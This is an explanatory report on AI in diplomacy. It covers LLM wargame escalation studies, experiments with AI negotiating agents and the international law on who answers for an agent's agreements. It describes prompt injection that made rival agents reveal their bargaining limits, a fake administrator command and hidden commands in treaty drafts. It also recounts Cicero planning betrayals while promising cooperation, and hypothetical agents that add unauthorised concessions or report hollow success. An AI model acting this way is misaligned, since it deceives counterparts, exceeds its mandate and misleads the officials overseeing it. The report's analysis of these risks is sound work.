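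The setting affected the models' choices more than the numbers did. In a story about a team losing a championship game, with the same chances and payoffs as the border dispute, the models chose the riskiest option 86 per cent of the time. Two of the models also received the problem in mathematical symbols with no story, and every time they said the options were equally good. When Payne gave the models the border dispute in French, they chose to escalate in 12 of 245 decisions, which is still rare, but they never did so in English.

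### Why the results differ so much

The 95 per cent in the nuclear study is a share of games, and a game counted if even one move reached the tactical level. The figures in the other two studies are based on individual decisions. The nuclear study reports 28 actions at or above the tactical level before the last turn, across all its games. Even if both players had taken another such action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent. That is still far more than 1 in 720, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

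The rewards also differed.

| Study | What the most forceful options offered | How often models chose them |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | More territory than milder options and, near a deadline, perhaps the only way to avoid defeat | At most 11% of choices at or above the tactical nuclear level |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, because the test ended with the answer | Under 2% of answers for nuclear use, 8–22% for nuclear threats |
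| Payne | The same average gain as negotiating, with a 75% chance of failure | 1 in 720 decisions in English |

In the prospect-theory study, escalating had an expected value of 0.5 (0.25 × 2.0), the same as negotiating. But this calculation left out casualties and sanctions, so a model that accounted for casualties or sanctions would value escalating at less than 0.5 and negotiate instead. This reason appeared in several models' explanations.

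The last turn of a game with a deadline was different. Suppose a player is behind, so that restraint means certain defeat, worth 0. If a nuclear strike has a 30% chance of winning the game and winning is worth 100, striking is worth 30 minus the damage from the strike and any retaliation. The simulation decided the winner by territory alone, and damaged forces would not matter after the last turn, so the damage in effect counted as zero and striking was better than restraint. If the damage had counted as 40, striking would have been worth −10, and the player should have accepted defeat.

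Before using a nuclear weapon on the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was no future turn in which to recover and that the alternative was certain defeat. This reasoning is sound in a game that ends there, but it would be terrible advice to a real government, which would still have to govern the country afterward. A ministry could make a similar mistake outside a war game. If it asks a model for the best way to prevent a rival's ships from entering a bay by Friday, the question leaves out any consequences beyond the bay or after Friday.

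### How models compare with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) provides a human baseline for judging whether models are too aggressive. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI models played it separately. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The discussions the models simulated between team members also contained too little disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions. A ministry that used such a model to simulate a debate in a foreign cabinet might therefore get the same moderate discussion whoever was in the cabinet. However, the models tested are now old, and the available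 actions did not include nuclear options.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with less experienced people. Groups of graduate students at American universities had played countries in crises over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and companies and agencies in a wildfire. In each round they chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus their instructors had written. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same materials. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

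With three to six options on a menu, a random choice would match the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, so the second-round agreement was roughly what guessing would produce. Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models and the students adapted differently as the crises became more complicated, but the study's design may also explain the low agreement. The students discussed the first-round results before choosing again. The published prompt requires a model to decide both rounds for every country in one answer, so the models apparently made their second choices without seeing those results. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, also had only one round, so its absence lowered the second-round average.

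The models' choices became more severe in the second round, as the students' generally did. But the models kept explaining their actions in terms of stability and cooperation. About a third of the explanations were mainly about stability and de-escalation, although that category also included deterrence. A minister who reads a recommendation to impose sanctions "to preserve stability" may be reassured and pay less attention to how severe the sanctions are.

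None of these comparisons tested how people decide after receiving a model's advice. Officials might ignore aggressive advice, and moderate advice could do harm if it persuaded them to stop looking for better options. An experiment could present the same crisis to similar groups of diplomats, give only some groups a model's recommendation, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models interact in such decisions, and for experts to answer their scenarios.

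### What a wargame can prove

A wargame is an exercise in which people play the sides in an imagined conflict. The nuclear simulations with AI produced alarming headlines, and Panda and Reddie (2026) criticised this use of wargaming in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a blog essay that agrees with them, says they distinguish a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis from what makes a wargame valuable. The essay adds that a wargame is useful for revealing how people think when information is poor, time is short and their institutions are pressuring them, not for calculating the best move.

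Proud Prophet, an American wargame held in 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange that destroyed the imaginary world. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that governments could control nuclear escalation. It could have this effect because people in government experienced the failure themselves. Claude may lose a game just as badly, but officials learn nothing from it unless someone studies the record.

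Human players also use nuclear weapons in war games, where nobody dies, as they did in Proud Prophet. This complicates the comparison in *AI Arms and Influence*, which calls the models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A fairer comparison would be with people playing Payne's game under his rules, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

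Panda and Reddie also argue that the escalation comes from the text on which companies train the models, in which writing about deterrence and coercion is common and writing about de-escalation is comparatively rare. A reply, also in War on the Rocks, proposes that the objectives of the game drive escalation instead. In its tests, models chose peaceful ways out until the game itself was changed. The tests covered only three cases with a few runs each, and the reply acknowledges that this limits its conclusions.

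The larger studies give the reply considerable support. Across Payne's two studies, Claude Sonnet 4 went from mostly negotiating or matching to frequently threatening cities when the rules rewarded escalation. But the rules can't explain everything. In one nuclear scenario about alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities. On the same questions in the multiple-choice test, GLM recommended nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE, another Chinese model. Training probably contributes to such differences, but outsiders can't trace them to particular texts because the companies don't publish their training data.

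Other AI simulations have produced less dramatic wars. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, reports that escalation often remained limited and that the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. In Payne's study, by contrast, 86 per cent of the games ended with one side gaining the five-point lead needed to win outright, and under the rules the rest went to whoever was ahead at the end. The RUSI essay also concludes that nuclear use is most plausible when the stakes are critical but do not threaten a state's existence. Its writer's tabletop exercises supported this conclusion, which is encouraging, but the two sets of results are not fully independent because the same person ran both and might have built the same assumptions into each.

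Simulations give better evidence of how a specific change affects a model's advice than of how often the model would recommend war in real life. If researchers keep the scenario and the list of options the same and change only the country, the language or the wording of the threat, a large difference in the answers must come from that change or from chance, and repeated runs can show which. Elbaum and Panter used this method to test whether different instructions reduce escalation. Before buying an AI adviser, a foreign ministry could run the same crisis with and without a deadline and check whether the advice changes for reasons its diplomats would accept.

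## What happens when AI agents negotiate

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, said that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". According to the Russian state news agency TASS, he told a conference that a negotiator can ask AI to sketch a diplomatic agreement, then ask how it could better reflect Russia's stance and argue for its concerns. He also said that people must verify the results and that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous for the world, as Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reported.

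Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main contacts with American negotiators on the war in Ukraine. The headline of UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) said that he was discussing the peace agreement with the help of AI, but the article quoted him talking about agreements in general. He did not disclose which model he had in mind or whether he had used one to prepare for any talks, and the Romanian news outlet Gândul noted that he had not said whether he used AI in the talks with the United States on Ukraine. His remarks show what a senior negotiator thinks AI is good for, but not whether AI shaped any proposal.

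Dmitriev was describing AI that helps one negotiator prepare. AI could also advise both sides, for instance if a mediator gave two delegations the same tool for drafting compromises. Or each government could give an agent a goal and let the agents bargain with each other. No governments are publicly known to have settled a dispute this way, so the evidence about it comes from experiments.

Even in preparation, a negotiator who keeps asking a model to strengthen one side's position may get drafts that are better argued but that the other side is less likely to sign. Rehearsal could correct for this. The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* describes how officials might practise against avatars built from their counterparts' speeches, writings and other records. It also warns that leaders who expected this might release misleading material to confuse the avatars. An avatar built mainly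 from public statements would also tend to repeat a government's public position, when the negotiator needs to know what the government would accept in private.

### How an instruction becomes a bargaining goal

An ambassador knows a great deal that written instructions leave out, such as which minister would resign over a concession, whereas an AI agent has only its instructions, any documents the ministry supplies and whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

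Suppose a government is negotiating with a neighbour about ship inspections in a shared strait and fishing quotas. If they fail to agree on an issue, the present arrangement for that issue continues. To the government, the present arrangement is worth 50 on inspections and 10 on fishing. The neighbour will accept a new fishing quota worth 20 to the government, but will sign an agreement on inspections only if they stop, which is worth 0 to the government. The government tells its AI agent to reach agreement on as many issues as possible.

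| Outcome | Points agreed | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| New quota, inspections left as they are | 1 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| New quota, inspections stop | 2 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

The agent chooses the last outcome, which is the worst of the three for the government. It has followed its instruction correctly, and a report of agreement on both points would make the negotiation look like a success.

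The ministry could give the agent the values instead, but they would have to be right. Suppose the neighbour offers a quota worth 40 in return for an end to inspections. The government should refuse, because it can already get 70. But the officials who wrote the agent's instructions may have valued the inspections at only 15, because they thought of smuggling and forgot that an ally uses the inspections to track arms shipments. The agent would then compare 40 with 15 + 20 = 35 and accept. It would make this mistake whenever the officials valued the inspections at less than 20.

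Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, includes a harmless example of an unstated interest. One agent bought the employee it represented the same snowboard he already had. The agents' instructions came from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes and did not always produce much detail.

An agent may also concede something it had no authority to offer. Human diplomats often agree to a text *ad referendum*, meaning subject to approval by their capital. A ministry could impose the same limit with software that holds back every offer until an official approves it. This is safer than an instruction in the prompt, which the model might not follow. Withdrawing an offer doesn't undo all of its effects. If an agent offers a neighbouring country an end to inspections and the ministry retracts the offer the next day, the neighbour will probably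 ask for it again, whether or not the offer was legally binding.

A goal of reaching agreement also encourages vague wording. If one government wants weekly inspections and the other wants none, both agents might accept "appropriate inspections". Diplomats sometimes choose vague wording on purpose. In 1967, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, and governments have argued ever since about whether this means all of them. The diplomats who negotiated it knew what they were leaving open, but two ministries that receive such a phrase from their agents may not realize it is ambiguous, and each could announce a different meaning at home.

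Finally, an agent usually needs to be given the minimum terms its government would accept, and a negotiator who prepares with a chatbot may type them in too. On a commercial service, this information goes to the supplier's computers, where an employee or hacker might get access to it or a court might order its disclosure. Dmitriev recommended Russian models, which would presumably keep the information in Russia. If both governments used the same foreign supplier, one company could hold both sides' minimum terms. The model might also suggest the same compromise to each side, but this would be weak evidence that the compromise was fair, since both suggestions would share the model's errors.

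### Whether Cicero won by talking

The best-known AI negotiator plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players represent European powers just before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a planner with a language model. The planner used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit those plans. In an online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

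A player with excellent tactics might do this without persuading anyone. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate tactical skill from persuasion. Seven copies of Cicero played one another in 180 games, and only three copies in each game could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 supply centres.

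Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which people played against Cicero and knew that an AI was taking part. Cicero won 20. It would have won about 14 by chance, because copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. But it was less persuasive than the human players. When Cicero suggested a move that a human player had not planned, the player adopted it 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when another person made the suggestion.

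Cicero also seemed to break its word less often than people did. Software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another, although only about half of the flags were correct. But *AI Deception* (2023) documents games in which Cicero planned a betrayal while promising cooperation, despite Meta's efforts to train it to be honest. An agent that rarely breaks its word can still commit a few serious betrayals, and a government would care most about those.

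People were less honest with Cicero than with each other. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to it (273) as deliberate lies, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to other people (45). They also suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. If a government sent an agent to negotiate, the other side might similarly lie to the agent more and believe it less.

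Meta built Cicero specially for the board game Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that puts the state of the board into words so that ordinary LLMs can play without extra training. In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked four models' promises over eight games each, and the models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of them. They usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke most promises to support another player or join an attack. Some of the broken promises may have been blunders, because failing to act counted as breaking a promise. Another LLM judged the promises, and its repeated runs agreed on 84 per cent of a sample. We can't compare these rates directly with Cicero's, which are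 shares of all messages rather than of promises.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One small model won three games out of ten with the basic prompt and nine out of ten with a prompt that included the advice that holding its position never wins. That advice is fairly good in the game Diplomacy, but in real talks a negotiator often does well to hold a position and wait.

### Agents that buy, sell and rent

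The largest experiments are about ordinary commerce. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The first version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives a later total of 182,812.

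Warm agents, which were friendly and showed understanding of the other side, reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more for themselves from a deal but created less value for the two sides together. The best all-round agent prepared carefully, working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations.

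According to MIT Sloan, the agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It told them to be honest because it would not see the answer. Whenever an offer was worse than what the other agent had revealed, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" The other agents rated it among the least satisfying 4 per cent to negotiate with. Duffy and colleagues found a similar weakness when a player in their Diplomacy games inserted a fake command from an administrator. This improved a hostile player's attitude in 31 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent for ordinary lying, though they tested it on only one small model. A ministry's bottom line can therefore leak to the other side as well as to the supplier.

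Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. Only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, before counting the cost of delay. But the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. A ministry that judged its agents by how often they reached agreement would miss this difference.

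The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, where bargaining theory predicted 1.25. When each round of delay reduced the possible gain, the agents lost 21 to 34 per cent of it. Three rounds between agents might take seconds, so the delay would matter more if a government had to approve each offer.

The choice of model supplier affected how buyers and sellers split the gain from a deal. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The level of patience set in the instructions mattered more, and explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices, perhaps because a patience setting changes how much an agent gains by waiting, while "bargain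 hard" mainly changes the agent's tone.

In *Project Deal*, AI agents traded real goods for 69 Anthropic employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving them beforehand. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of two runs, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the company was testing its own products. Still, a small delegation using a cheaper, weaker model might do slightly worse on every issue without finding out.

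Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared LLMs with people under the same conditions and found that both achieved similar total gains. As *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises the result, the LLMs made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more offers refused. Some refusals are useful in diplomacy, because a minister who has asked for more and been turned down can tell parliament that the government tried.

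### From a sale to a treaty

A treaty usually needs approval from people who did not negotiate it. Suppose an agent can choose between two drafts, and having no treaty is worth 60. The first draft is worth 70 and has a 90 per cent chance of being approved by parliament. The second is worth 80 but has only a 30 per cent chance.

First draft: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69

Other draft: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66

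An agent that considers only the terms will choose the draft worth 80, although the government can expect to do better with the other draft. Estimating the chance of approval is hard for people too. In 2016, the Colombian government and the FARC rebels signed a peace agreement after four years of talks, but voters rejected it by less than half a percentage point. The two sides had to renegotiate it before Congress approved a revised version.

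Negotiating governments will also have to deal with each other again. In the competition, each negotiation was a single encounter, so an agent that tricked its opponent did not have to face that opponent's distrust later. The game Diplomacy does reward players for keeping allies from one turn to the next, and this may have held one model back. OpenAI's o3 was clearly better than Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, when players could not send messages, but there was no clear difference when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its friends. That reluctance might be a weakness in a game, but a foreign ministry would often want it in an agent.

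Pozniak and Sania add that diplomacy has no fixed list of moves. A delegation can bring up a new issue, and negotiators can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Governments also pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at once, so there is no single score for deciding who won.

The failures in these experiments probably transfer to diplomacy better than the success rates do. The deal rate of 98.9 per cent depends on the contract, the payoffs and the fact that no parliament had to approve the deal. An agent that can be tricked into revealing its limit when negotiating over a chair might also reveal it in talks about a border, since the weakness is in the model. Newer models may resist such tricks better than GPT-4o-mini did, but a foreign intelligence service would try harder than the competitors did.

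### Agreements that people miss

The case for AI in negotiation is strongest when there are many issues. Ten issues with three options each produce 59,049 possible packages. That is too many for any delegation to discuss, but software can score them all in moments if someone has specified what each side values.

Many of the best packages trade one issue for another. Suppose the neighbour in the earlier example cares mainly about fish. The government divides 100 points between the issues, giving 80 to inspections and 20 to fishing, and the neighbour does the reverse. If they split the difference on both, each gets 40 + 10 = 50. If the government gets its way on inspections and the neighbour on fishing, each gets 80. Tired negotiators who take the issues one at a time can easily miss such a trade.

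Real negotiations also produce more text than people can read. In Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, described the talks on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments. She thought AI could have helped map each country's position. AI used this way supplies material to negotiators, and an official can check a mistaken entry against the comment it came from.

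Finding the best trade is harder when governments hide their priorities. The neighbour might pretend to care about inspections so that it can demand something in return for accepting them. A tool that advised both sides could collect their real priorities in confidence, but only if both trusted its operator. Even then, each side would have a reason to exaggerate, however capable the AI was. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises it.

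The experiments show that agents can find most of the available gains when the rules and payoffs are clear. Qian and colleagues found similar totals for agents and people, so the experiments don't yet show that agents find more. For now, AI seems most useful for suggesting packages that negotiators can examine and reject. Ramos said that such tools should be built to help negotiators understand each other, not to "beat the person in front of me". A negotiator who followed Dmitriev's method could also ask the model which of Russia's demands matter least to Russia and most to the other side.

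## Who answers for what an AI system says or agrees

Suppose two neighbouring countries agree that each will let the other's fishing boats shelter in its ports during storms. They plan to record this in an exchange of notes, a common kind of treaty in which each government sends the other a letter containing the same terms. One foreign ministry authorises an AI agent to settle the wording with the neighbour's embassy. While trading drafts, the agent adds that boats may also enter "for repairs and resupply", a concession no minister has approved. The neighbour accepts the text and closes its repair yard on that coast.

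The neighbour will ask whether international law requires the other government to honour the new clause. Parliament will ask which officials let it happen, and the ministry may ask the AI's supplier to pay for the damage. The answers can differ, because a state may have to honour a clause even if none of its officials did anything wrong, and an official may lose a job over a clause that binds nobody. Some writers fear an accountability gap, in which harm has occurred but others cannot properly require any person or body to explain it, correct it or bear the consequences.

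### Whether anyone is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in a 2004 article, "The Responsibility Gap". He started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and have enough control to change it. The maker of a conventional program writes each rule and so can answer for the result. But a machine that learns keeps changing its own rules, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either one, so societies would have to stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Unlike Matthias's machines, most LLMs don't keep learning while a ministry uses them. But nobody writes their rules, so his point about prediction still applies.

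Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps. The table applies them to the fishing agreement.

| Gap | What is missing | In the fishing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody wanted the clause, and nobody was clearly careless |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to those it affected | The desk officer can't say why the agent added repairs |
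| Public accountability | An official who can explain the decision to the public | The minister has nothing useful to tell parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job | The lawyers thought the desk was checking the drafts, and the desk thought the lawyers were |

A ministry could quickly close the last of these gaps by naming the person who must compare every draft with the minister's instructions. The second is harder to close because, when an official asks the agent for its reasons, an LLM can give a plausible reason that is unrelated to how the clause got there.

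The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the opposite result, in which the blame falls on a person who had little control. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

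Something similar could happen in a foreign ministry. A junior officer who has to approve 200 AI drafts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If a draft causes a diplomatic incident, the records will show the officer's approval but probably not the manager's decision about the workload. When the State Department explained its map of Africa, it blamed a hasty team member and did not mention software. This resembles Elish's cases, though that person may really have been careless.

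Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", think that existing duties cover these cases. The owner of a dog that has bitten before can't predict when it will bite again, but is still at fault for letting it run loose in a playground. In the same way, officials who know that an AI agent may add terms to a draft can be at fault for letting it negotiate unchecked, even if they could not have predicted which terms. Balakrishnan's remark that people cannot delegate accountability reflects a similar view.

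This objection is convincing for the fishing agreement as described, because somebody should have compared the final draft with the minister's instructions. It is less convincing if the ministry had tested the agent thoroughly and two experienced officers had read the draft and missed an ambiguous phrase. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same can happen when a human drafts the text. The neighbour would still have closed its repair yard and want to know its legal position. International law can often settle this without blaming an official, because its general rules on state responsibility don't require proof of fault, though particular obligations may.

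### When an act counts as the state's own

No treaty sets special rules for AI systems that speak for foreign ministries, so lawyers apply the general ones. The main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. International courts treat much of it as a statement of existing law, although it isn't a treaty. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as that state's act.

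Under article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. A foreign ministry is an organ, but an AI agent probably isn't, because an organ is normally a person or entity that has this status under the state's own law, and no state is known to have given it to software. This may not matter much in practice, because the ministry chose to run the agent and send messages through it, so sending them is most naturally seen as the ministry's own conduct.

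Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions, provided it was acting in an official capacity. In 1929, for example, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and then shot him. The officers had clearly gone beyond their duties, but they had used their status as officers and the means that came with it. Spain had given a practical reason for such a rule in 1898. If governments could disown agents who broke their orders, outsiders would rarely be able to prove what the orders had been. That reason applies at least as strongly to an AI agent, because its instructions are in a file that other governments can't read.

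A government might argue that its software malfunctioned and that the state itself never acted. If the AI is only a tool, article 7 doesn't fit perfectly, since it was written for people and institutions that exceed their powers. But the government would then be in the position of someone whose tool failed, and article 23 excuses a breach caused by events beyond a state's control only if they make it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation. The excuse is also unavailable if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A ministry that knowingly used a system prone to fabrication would have trouble meeting these conditions. It also couldn't excuse a breach by citing a domestic rule that forbade AI agents to make offers.

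Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as the state's only if they are acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice set a high standard for control. It found that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the contra rebels, whom it had financed and equipped, because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. By the same reasoning, buying an AI company's products doesn't make a government responsible for everything the company does.

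Outsourcing could weaken the neighbour's position. If the ministry's own staff run the agent, its acts are attributable to the state under article 7 even if it exceeded its instructions. That rule does not cover private parties who fall only under article 8. If a contractor runs the agent and the agent goes beyond the task the ministry set, the ministry could argue that this was not the state's act. The argument would fail if the state's law had given the contractor governmental powers, because article 7 covers such bodies too.

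Under article 11, conduct that was not originally a state's own can also become its act if the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, which requires more than general approval. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupation became Iran's act once the country's leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it. India neither told Grok to translate Modi's greeting to the Maldives nor adopted the English version, so the false translation was not India's act. It could have become India's act if the prime minister's office had reposted it as an official text.

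A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaks a legal obligation. An AI-written note that insults a foreign president is the act of the state that sends it, but it usually breaks no legal obligation. The offended government can complain or recall its ambassador, though it probably has no legal claim to compensation.

### Whether the new clause binds

Another question is whether the state consented to the clause in the fishing agreement at all. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on consent, and courts apply many of them even to states that never joined the convention.

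Suppose first that the agent sent the final note itself and no official saw it. Under article 7 of the convention, a person can express a state's consent if he or she holds "full powers", a document naming the state's representative, or if the governments' practice or other circumstances show that they intended to do without the document. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers never need it. Under article 8, an act by someone without this authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The ministry would therefore argue that the agent was at most an unauthorised envoy and that the clause binds nobody.

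If the two ministries had already concluded a dozen agreements by exchanging notes through the same official account, the neighbour could reasonably reply that the ministry itself consented and the agent only delivered the message. Many diplomatic notes carry a ministry's stamp and an official's initials, not a minister's signature. The convention refers to persons, so it doesn't settle whether software is more like an envoy without authority or a ministry's stamp. No court appears to have decided the question.

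If the foreign minister signed the note without noticing the clause, the neighbour's case is much stronger, because the minister had authority to commit the state and each possible ground for getting out of the commitment is narrow.

- Article 46 concerns domestic law. If the constitution required parliament to approve the agreement, the state could rely on this only if the violation was obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith, and the rule was of fundamental importance.
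- Article 47 concerns limits on a representative's authority. Such a limit doesn't undo the consent unless the other side knew of it beforehand. An instruction to settle the wording only, if it appeared nowhere except in the agent's prompt, would not help the ministry. It also limited the agent and not the minister who signed.
- Article 48 concerns errors about a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. A state can't use it if its own conduct contributed to the error or if it had reason to suspect one.
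- Article 79 lets the parties correct a text that they agree contains an error. The correction normally applies from the beginning, but the neighbour would have to accept that the clause was a mistake.

The Temple of Preah Vihear case shows why a minister's failure to read a text would count against the ministry. In the early 1900s, Siam, now Thailand, lacked the technical means to map its frontier with French-ruled Cambodia, so it asked French officers to do it. Their map put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the treaty required the border to follow the watershed and that the line on the map did not. But Siamese officials had received the map in 1908 and raised no objection. In 1962 the International Court of Justice ruled that Thailand had accepted the map, and that a state can't plead an error that it helped to cause or could have avoided. A ministry that lets a supplier's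 AI write its treaty text and doesn't check the result is in a similar position to Siam's.

The outcome would also change if the neighbour had tricked the agent, for instance by hiding a command in one of its drafts. Article 49 lets a state escape a treaty that another negotiating state induced it to conclude by fraud. The ministry would have to prove the fraud, and might not be able to if it hadn't kept the messages.

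| What happened | Does the clause bind? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the note, and the ministry objected at once | Probably not | No authorised person gave the state's consent |
| The agent sent the note through an account that both sides had used to conclude earlier agreements | Unclear | Practice may show that the ministry itself consented |
| The foreign minister signed without noticing the clause | Probably | The minister had authority and could have read the text |
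| The neighbour planted a hidden command in its draft | The ministry can probably escape it | Fraud |
| The ministry noticed the clause but admitted boats for repairs for a year | Almost certainly | The ministry accepted the clause by its conduct |

Prompt action matters in most of these cases because, under article 45, a state loses the right to rely on an error or fraud if it learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty were valid. To challenge the treaty, it normally has to notify the other side in writing, give its reasons and wait at least three months before acting, unless the matter is especially urgent.

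If a court found the treaty invalid, each side could require the other to restore the earlier situation as far as possible, and visits that boats had already made in good faith would not become unlawful. But if no treaty ever came into existence, the United Nations convention has no rule about who pays for the closed repair yard. The neighbour could invoke estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a clear position when another state has relied on it to its detriment. It would first have to show that a sentence written by an agent counted as the state's position, which again raises the question about the rubber stamp.

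The law is much clearer if the clause does bind and port officials turn away a boat that needs repairs. Their refusal is an act of the state and breaches the treaty, so the state owes reparation. It could owe less if the neighbour negligently added to its own loss, for example by closing its yard the day after the notes were exchanged.

### Promises without a treaty

A government can also bind itself through a public statement, without any other state accepting it. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but during 1974 its president and ministers said in press conferences, a television interview and a speech at the UN that France was about to end its atmospheric tests. That December, the court ruled that these statements legally bound France to hold no more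 such tests, so the court no longer had to decide the claims.

The court reached the opposite result in a case about the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. In 1975, Mali's head of state had told a reporter that his government would comply with a mediation commission's decision even if the border ran through the capital, Bamako. In 1986, a chamber of the court held that this was not a binding promise, reasoning that the two governments could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one.

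The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) set out when a state's unilateral declaration is legally binding. The declaration must be public, show a will to be bound, and come from an authority with the power to make it, such as a president or foreign minister. Its terms must be clear and specific, and a court should interpret them narrowly if in doubt. The court should also consider the circumstances and how other governments reacted. The state can't arbitrarily withdraw a binding promise, and a court judging a withdrawal will consider how far others have relied on the promise.

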